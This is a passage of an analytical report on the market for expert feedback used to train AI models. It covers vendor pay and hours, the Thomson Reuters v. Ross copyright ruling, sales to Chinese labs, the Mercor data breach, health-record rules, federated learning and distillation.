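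Those who do work may not work many hours. Two thirds of Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $409 million, which at $110 an hour pays for 3.7 million hours. Divided among 30,000 people over 26 weeks, that is less than five hours a week each. The figures come from different months and sources, so the true average could easily be twice as high, but that would still be closer to a side job than to full-time work. The average doesn't show whether experts have little time to offer or the vendor has little work for them. Katya and Chris described waiting for tasks and racing to claim them, which suggests that writers, at least, would have worked more if they could.

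What expert feedback costs and who supplies it depend largely on what else the experts could be doing. In TBPN Digest's *Handshake CEO Garrett Lord* (2025), Handshake's chief executive said its experts earned $60 to $100 an hour, compared with $23 for a teaching assistantship. That gives doctoral students an obvious reason to accept, but busy specialists have much less reason. Only 1.2% of the physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed its paid evaluation. Higher pay would probably bring in more of them, but the work would still take time from patients and sleep as well as from other paid work.

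A weak job market has made the first kind of expert easier to hire. In August 2025, job postings on Handshake's site were down by more than 16% from a year earlier, while applications per job were up by 26%. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who take on extra work, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them know their subject well, but recent graduates have had less time to learn what seems hardest to find in public documents, such as when a normal-looking contract is dangerous. Developers who hire the experts who are easiest to find may therefore get plenty of textbook knowledge but too little practical judgement.

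Too few buyers seek feedback from dispatchers and court clerks. If dispatchers chose between two delivery routes 5,000 times, about the number of choices between molecules that Novartis collected, the work would take 167 hours at two minutes per choice. At $50 an hour, multiplied by 1.5 for markup, it would cost about $12,500, less than ClinAlign paid its physicians.

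## Who holds the expert feedback, and can others obtain it?

A delivery company that has no record of dispatchers' choices between routes can pay dispatchers to make some, but it can't pay anyone to recreate the past five years of failed deliveries. So whether a newcomer can catch up depends on what it is missing, and people often use the word "data" for four different things.

Suppose a paediatrician uses AI tools to help with a feverish two-year-old. The guideline she looks up is a reference text. Her choice between two of a model's replies to the parent is an expert judgement. Whether the child recovered at home or went to hospital two days later is an outcome. What she typed into a clinical search tool that morning is a professional's question, which shows what doctors want to know and how they ask it. The likely holders differ by field:

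| | Medicine | Law | Chemistry | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | journals, clinical publishers | courts (free), legal publishers | journals, patent offices (free) | few exist |
| Judgements of answers | OpenAI, data vendors | Harvey, data vendors | drug companies | no known collection |
| Outcomes | hospitals, health-record companies, insurers | courts, law firms | drug companies | carriers, retailers |
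| Professionals' questions | OpenEvidence, OpenAI | legal publishers, Harvey | makers of literature-search tools | makers of planning software |

### Reference texts and the Ross case

Texts are the easiest of the four to obtain. Court judgments and many journal articles are free, and publishers license much of the rest. A newcomer can also manage without the best collections, with some loss of quality. In Vals AI's test of legal research, ChatGPT with ordinary web search matched the legal products on accuracy but scored six points lower on sources.

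Publishers can, however, stop a competitor from copying what their editors have added. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million court judgments, which nobody owns. Ross needed examples to train the software to recognise a good answer, so it hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments. The drafters labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant, which was a form of expert feedback.

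For thousands of the questions, the drafters relied on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. A headnote is an editor's short statement of one point of law in a judgment, with a link to the passage it comes from. The passage that drafters labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore obtained both the editors' wording and their judgement about which passage answers which question.

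Thomson Reuters sued Ross, and in February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He also ruled that the copying was not fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. A federal appeals court upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026. The opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, finds a "creative spark" in the headnotes and stresses that Ross used them for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

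The ruling's implications for other developers are less clear. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of a group that represents copyright owners. But Ross's software only returned existing passages and wrote nothing new, so a developer of a general model could argue that its use is different. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force, since Thomson Reuters told its editors to follow the language of the court opinions they summarized in most cases.

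Even if the ruling stands everywhere, a newcomer can lawfully hire lawyers to read the free judgments and write questions. If each question takes 15 minutes at $100 an hour, and a vendor charges 1.5 times that rate, replacing the 2,243 headnotes would cost about $84,000, and replacing the questions in all 25,000 memos would cost about $940,000. Matching all of Westlaw would cost far more, but Ross did not need all of it to train its search engine.

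### Judgements that anyone can commission

OpenAI has the largest collection of physicians' judgements that any developer has described. Its 700,000 reviews average about 2,700 for each physician in its network. The reviews are private, but other companies can approach the same reviewers, who could do similar work for them unless their contracts forbid it. *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, published by Becker's, names 13 physicians who worked on HealthBench and their health systems, including UPMC, Mass General Brigham and Stanford. Many of the HealthBench physicians also helped to develop ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. Rivals could also recruit from the roughly one million other doctors in the United States.

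A newcomer may not need 700,000 reviews. ClinAlign's physicians judged and corrected material for 7,034 public questions at a cost of about $15,000, though they relied on drafts written by GPT-5.1.

Data vendors spread expertise further because they serve competing laboratories. Mercor's customers include the three largest American developers and newer laboratories such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to 茄子's Chinese summary. A customer may own the labels it ordered, but the vendor keeps its list of experts and its experience of running such projects. Foody presents this as a benefit of working with both AI laboratories and ordinary companies: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other."

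Google planned to leave Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in the company, because rival laboratories feared leaks of strategic and technical information, according to a Reuters report cited in Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*.

Vendors also have a good reason to sell the same dataset more than once. Suppose a vendor pays experts $1 million to produce a dataset and sells it for $1.5 million, earning $500,000. Selling it to a second customer for only $500,000 would double those earnings, because the experts have already done the work. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, calls resold datasets the most profitable thing these companies sell. A laboratory can presumably pay extra for exclusive rights to the labels it ordered, but the vendor can still ask the same experts to write different questions about the same subject for someone else.

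### Sales to Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers already buy from American vendors. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with them. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cautions that the estimate covers a broad category of services, with no separate figure for the simulated environments used to train AI agents.

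In December 2026 the heads of Mercor and a rival vendor, Micro1, quarrelled publicly about such sales. RB.RU's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026), a Russian summary of a Forbes article, mentions an accusation that Mercor had sold OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to China. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue. That would be at most about $6 million for the first half of 2026. If this figure and the $500 million are both right, nearly all of the Chinese spending goes to other vendors. Mercor hopes to win more Chinese customers from its planned office in Asia.

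American politicians may close this route. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, but Roko's Basilisk points out that they don't cover expert judgement. Representative Michael McCaul has warned vendors that they must stop working for China if they want American government contracts, according to a New York Post report relayed by People's Daily Online in *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026).

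If Chinese companies lost access to American vendors, they would have to rely on their own experts, whom they have started to recruit. According to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), Alibaba's platform Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $74) for tasks that can take hours. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger part in such work. Losing American vendors would probably slow Chinese laboratories down for a while, especially in fields that depend on American law or clinical practice, though these are the fields their customers need least.

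### Open datasets

Newcomers can also start with experts' work that others have published:

| Dataset | Expert work it contains |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians for 5,000 conversations |
| Real-POCQi | 1,156 comparisons of answers by 149 physicians |
| PRBench, legal part | 9,092 criteria for 500 tasks |
| Novartis molecule pairs | chemists' choices, 1,000 of which now serve as test questions |
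| Amazon delivery routes | 6,112 routes that drivers followed, with Amazon's quality labels |

These collections are useful but small. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, while OpenAI's physicians have reviewed 140 times as many outputs. Most open datasets are also tests. A developer that trains on a test can no longer use it to measure progress, unless the developer sets some questions aside, as Gunjal and colleagues did. Every competitor can also use a public dataset, so it can help a newcomer get started but not stay ahead.

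### Documents from past jobs

Professionals may sell their judgement, but usually not the documents they wrote at work, which tend to belong to their employers or their employers' clients. AI developers would like both. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes how laboratories hire people from an industry when its companies refuse to share their data. Mercor also advertised for a start-up's founder or chief technology officer who could "authorize access to a substantial, production codebase", and told TechCrunch that a few had accepted.

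Most contractors don't hold the expert feedback they provide. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake had asked contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs after removing anything confidential. Each contractor must therefore decide what counts as confidential, perhaps years after signing an agreement with an employer. A lawyer can easily delete the client's name from an old contract, but the confidential part may be the unusual terms that make the contract useful for training.

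A class action against Mercor alleges, among other things, that it trained customers' models on materials that may belong to other companies, according to a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor disputes the claims. Chinese platforms rely on their contracts with the professionals, which Novaknown says give the platforms broad rights to reuse the work commercially. But these contracts can transfer only rights that the professionals own.

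Even when experts share no documents, it is hard to separate their expertise from confidential information. Suppose a lawyer writes in a rubric that a good answer rejects any liability limit below two years' fees. She may have learned this from general practice, or she may be disclosing her old firm's private negotiating position for one large client. Neither the vendor nor the developer can tell which from the rubric.

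### The Mercor breach

Developers who treat expert feedback as a competitive advantage have to trust their vendors' security. In March 2026 a hacking group named TeamPCP obtained the login details of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI models. On 27 March the group used them to publish two versions of LiteLLM with hidden code that collected passwords and access keys. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor confirmed it was among the thousands of companies affected, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

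A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to court filings and the hackers, this included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. These add up to slightly more than four terabytes, which leaves little room for a large separate collection of training data. The data could still include rubrics and a laboratory's instructions to experts, since these are text, and even ten thousand rubrics would fit in a fraction of a gigabyte.

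The instructions may be more sensitive than the data. The Next Web notes that a competitor can replicate a dataset more easily than the method behind it, such as how a laboratory selects its data and tells experts to label it. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed that the data or the methods leaked. Meta stopped its work with Mercor anyway and had not resumed it by July, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. The harm to the experts is better established. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions over the exposure of contractors' personal information, including biometric data and screenshots.

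The hackers allegedly wanted $1 million for a non-exclusive copy of the data. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter compares this with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor pays its contractors each day, so the asking price equals about 16 hours of their pay. Kannegieter stresses that it is unclear how much labelled data the hackers took, and a buyer would not know the quality of the files, so the data may be less of a bargain than the price suggests. He also worries that companies will invest less in expert data if others can get it by hacking.

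### A million questions a day

OpenEvidence receives more than a million questions a day from American physicians. Feng and colleagues note that the companies that run such platforms seldom release the questions. OpenEvidence gave them a sample of 3,600 for their study. The 620 that physicians rated, fewer than the platform receives in a minute, are now public.

Such records show which problems doctors face and how much detail they leave out when busy, so a developer can train and test on realistic cases. The platform may also be able to see whether a doctor rephrased the question, opened a reference or gave up. If doctors rated one answer in 100, they would produce 10,000 ratings a day and reach OpenAI's 700,000 reviews in 70 days. But these ratings would be less reliable than they seem, because many doctors ask about fields other than their own.

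Newcomers can buy some records of this kind. Huang and Wang (2026), in *AI 数据公司凶猛*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, report that records of what users did in an application sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $150 to $440), and that a record of a complete piece of work can sell for about 10,000 yuan. Buying 10,000 of the cheaper records would cost between $1.5 million and $4.4 million. When the founder of one profitable AI application asked a friend at the model developer DeepSeek about technical trends, the friend suggested selling data instead of making products. Developers have become more careful buyers, though, and some now test whether a dataset improves their model and blacklist vendors whose data is poor.

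Developers have cheaper substitutes for OpenEvidence's questions. Language models wrote most of HealthBench's conversations, ClinAlign took its questions from public collections, and any hospital that runs its own chat service, as NYU Langone does, can study what its staff ask. None of these matches OpenEvidence's range of specialties, but a newcomer aiming to serve one specialty needs only a few thousand realistic questions, which a dozen cooperative clinics could supply within months.

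### What happened afterwards

Outcomes are the hardest of the four to replace, because a newcomer can't hire anyone to produce them quickly. Suppose one feverish child in 200 turns out to have a serious infection. A developer that wants 100 such cases, to learn which warning signs came first, needs records of 20,000 children. A clinic that sees ten feverish children each working day would take about eight years to collect them, while a hospital group that sees 1,000 a day already has that many from the past month.

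These records could also help when experts disagree. Three paediatricians may have different thresholds for sending a child to hospital, and recorded outcomes can show roughly how many infections each threshold would have missed and how many unnecessary trips it would have caused. Families and doctors would still have to decide how many unnecessary trips are worth making to catch one infection early. The records are also incomplete, because if a child went to hospital and recovered, nobody knows what would have happened at home.

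In the United States, the HIPAA privacy rule binds hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. They may use identifiable records to treat patients and review their own care, but they generally need patients' permission to use those records to build a product for others. The rule no longer applies to records once someone has removed 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates, or an expert has determined that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The holder may then sell the records or train models on them. Removing exact dates can also remove useful information about timing, such as that a child came back two days later, unless someone records the interval first.

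The rule therefore lets whoever has the records decide whether to share them. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use, has pooled records of hundreds of millions of patients in a database called Cosmos, which researchers at participating hospitals can study. A start-up has no right to demand the same access. In the European Union, by contrast, the European Health Data Space regulation will require hospitals and other holders to make many kinds of records available for approved purposes, including training algorithms. This requirement will mostly apply from 2029, and users will have to work with the records inside a secure system.

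Drug companies have a similar problem. Each has years of measurements on failed compounds, and a newcomer could repeat those experiments only at great expense. Competitors would also benefit from the results, but no company wants to reveal which molecules it made.

Federated learning lets several companies train one model without exchanging their records. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a server. The server combines the changes and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. Because the changes can reveal something about the data, companies can mask them. For example, suppose training raises one parameter by 0.3 at company A and by 0.1 at company B. A adds a random number, say 7.2, to its change, and B subtracts the same number from its own. The server receives 7.5 and −7.1, which hide the individual changes but still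 add up to 0.4.

Ten drug companies used federated learning in MELLODDY, a project that ended in 2022, to jointly train a model that predicts how molecules behave in laboratory tests. Each company kept private the part of the model that made predictions for its own tests. Every company got better predictions than from its own data alone, although the benefit of additional data gradually levelled off. The project used measurements rather than chemists' opinions, but hospitals could use the same method to learn from doctors' corrections without sharing patients' notes. The method does little for a newcomer with no records, because the organizations that hold records have no reason to invite it to join.

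A newcomer to logistics can buy maps and traffic data, but not the knowledge that a particular bakery's loading bay is full by 11:00. Carriers learn such facts each time a delivery fails. The routes Amazon has made public contain few of them. Small carriers could pool their drivers' notes through the company that supplies their planning software. Each would learn from the others' failed deliveries but would also help its local rivals.

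### How strong is the lock-in?

A company with many professional users can hold several of these assets at once. The company behind a clinical tool receives doctors' questions and their responses to its answers. If the tool is part of a hospital's record system, the company could also learn what happened to the patients. Better answers would attract more doctors, whose use would supply more of this data, while a newcomer that buys 7,000 judgements gets a single batch.

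This argument is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. OpenEvidence has not explained how much its system learns from its users. General models overtook Harvey's first legal model even though Harvey had law firms as customers. A company may also lack the right to train on the data it holds. Harvey used no customer data for Tenet, although law firms' files are probably the best record of how lawyers negotiate.

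Expert judgements are also hard to keep private because a developer can learn from a strong model's answers. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Kannegieter recounts Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek did this to Claude on a large scale, and says that OpenAI has raised similar concerns with a committee of the US House of Representatives. The large American laboratories' terms generally forbid customers from using a model's outputs to develop competing models, but customers who do so are hard to distinguish from those who simply ask a lot of questions. Developers can avoid breaking such terms by distilling open models whose licences allow it.

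In ClinAlign, GPT-5.1's draft rubrics produced most of the small model's gain on HealthBench Hard, which gives some idea of how much can pass from one model to another. A laboratory that paid for hundreds of thousands of expert judgements therefore can't easily stop others from benefiting once it sells access to its model. Kannegieter concludes that if rivals can distil models and steal expert data, access to computing power becomes a more important long-term advantage.

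But distillation can't supply what the first model never learned. Questioning GPT or Claude won't reveal which feverish children came back to a particular hospital, or why a drug company abandoned a compound in 2019, unless those facts were in its training data. A newcomer would have to reach an agreement with whoever holds the records or spend years collecting its own. Hospitals and carriers may therefore have more bargaining power than AI laboratories in this respect, even though the laboratories have spent far more on experts.
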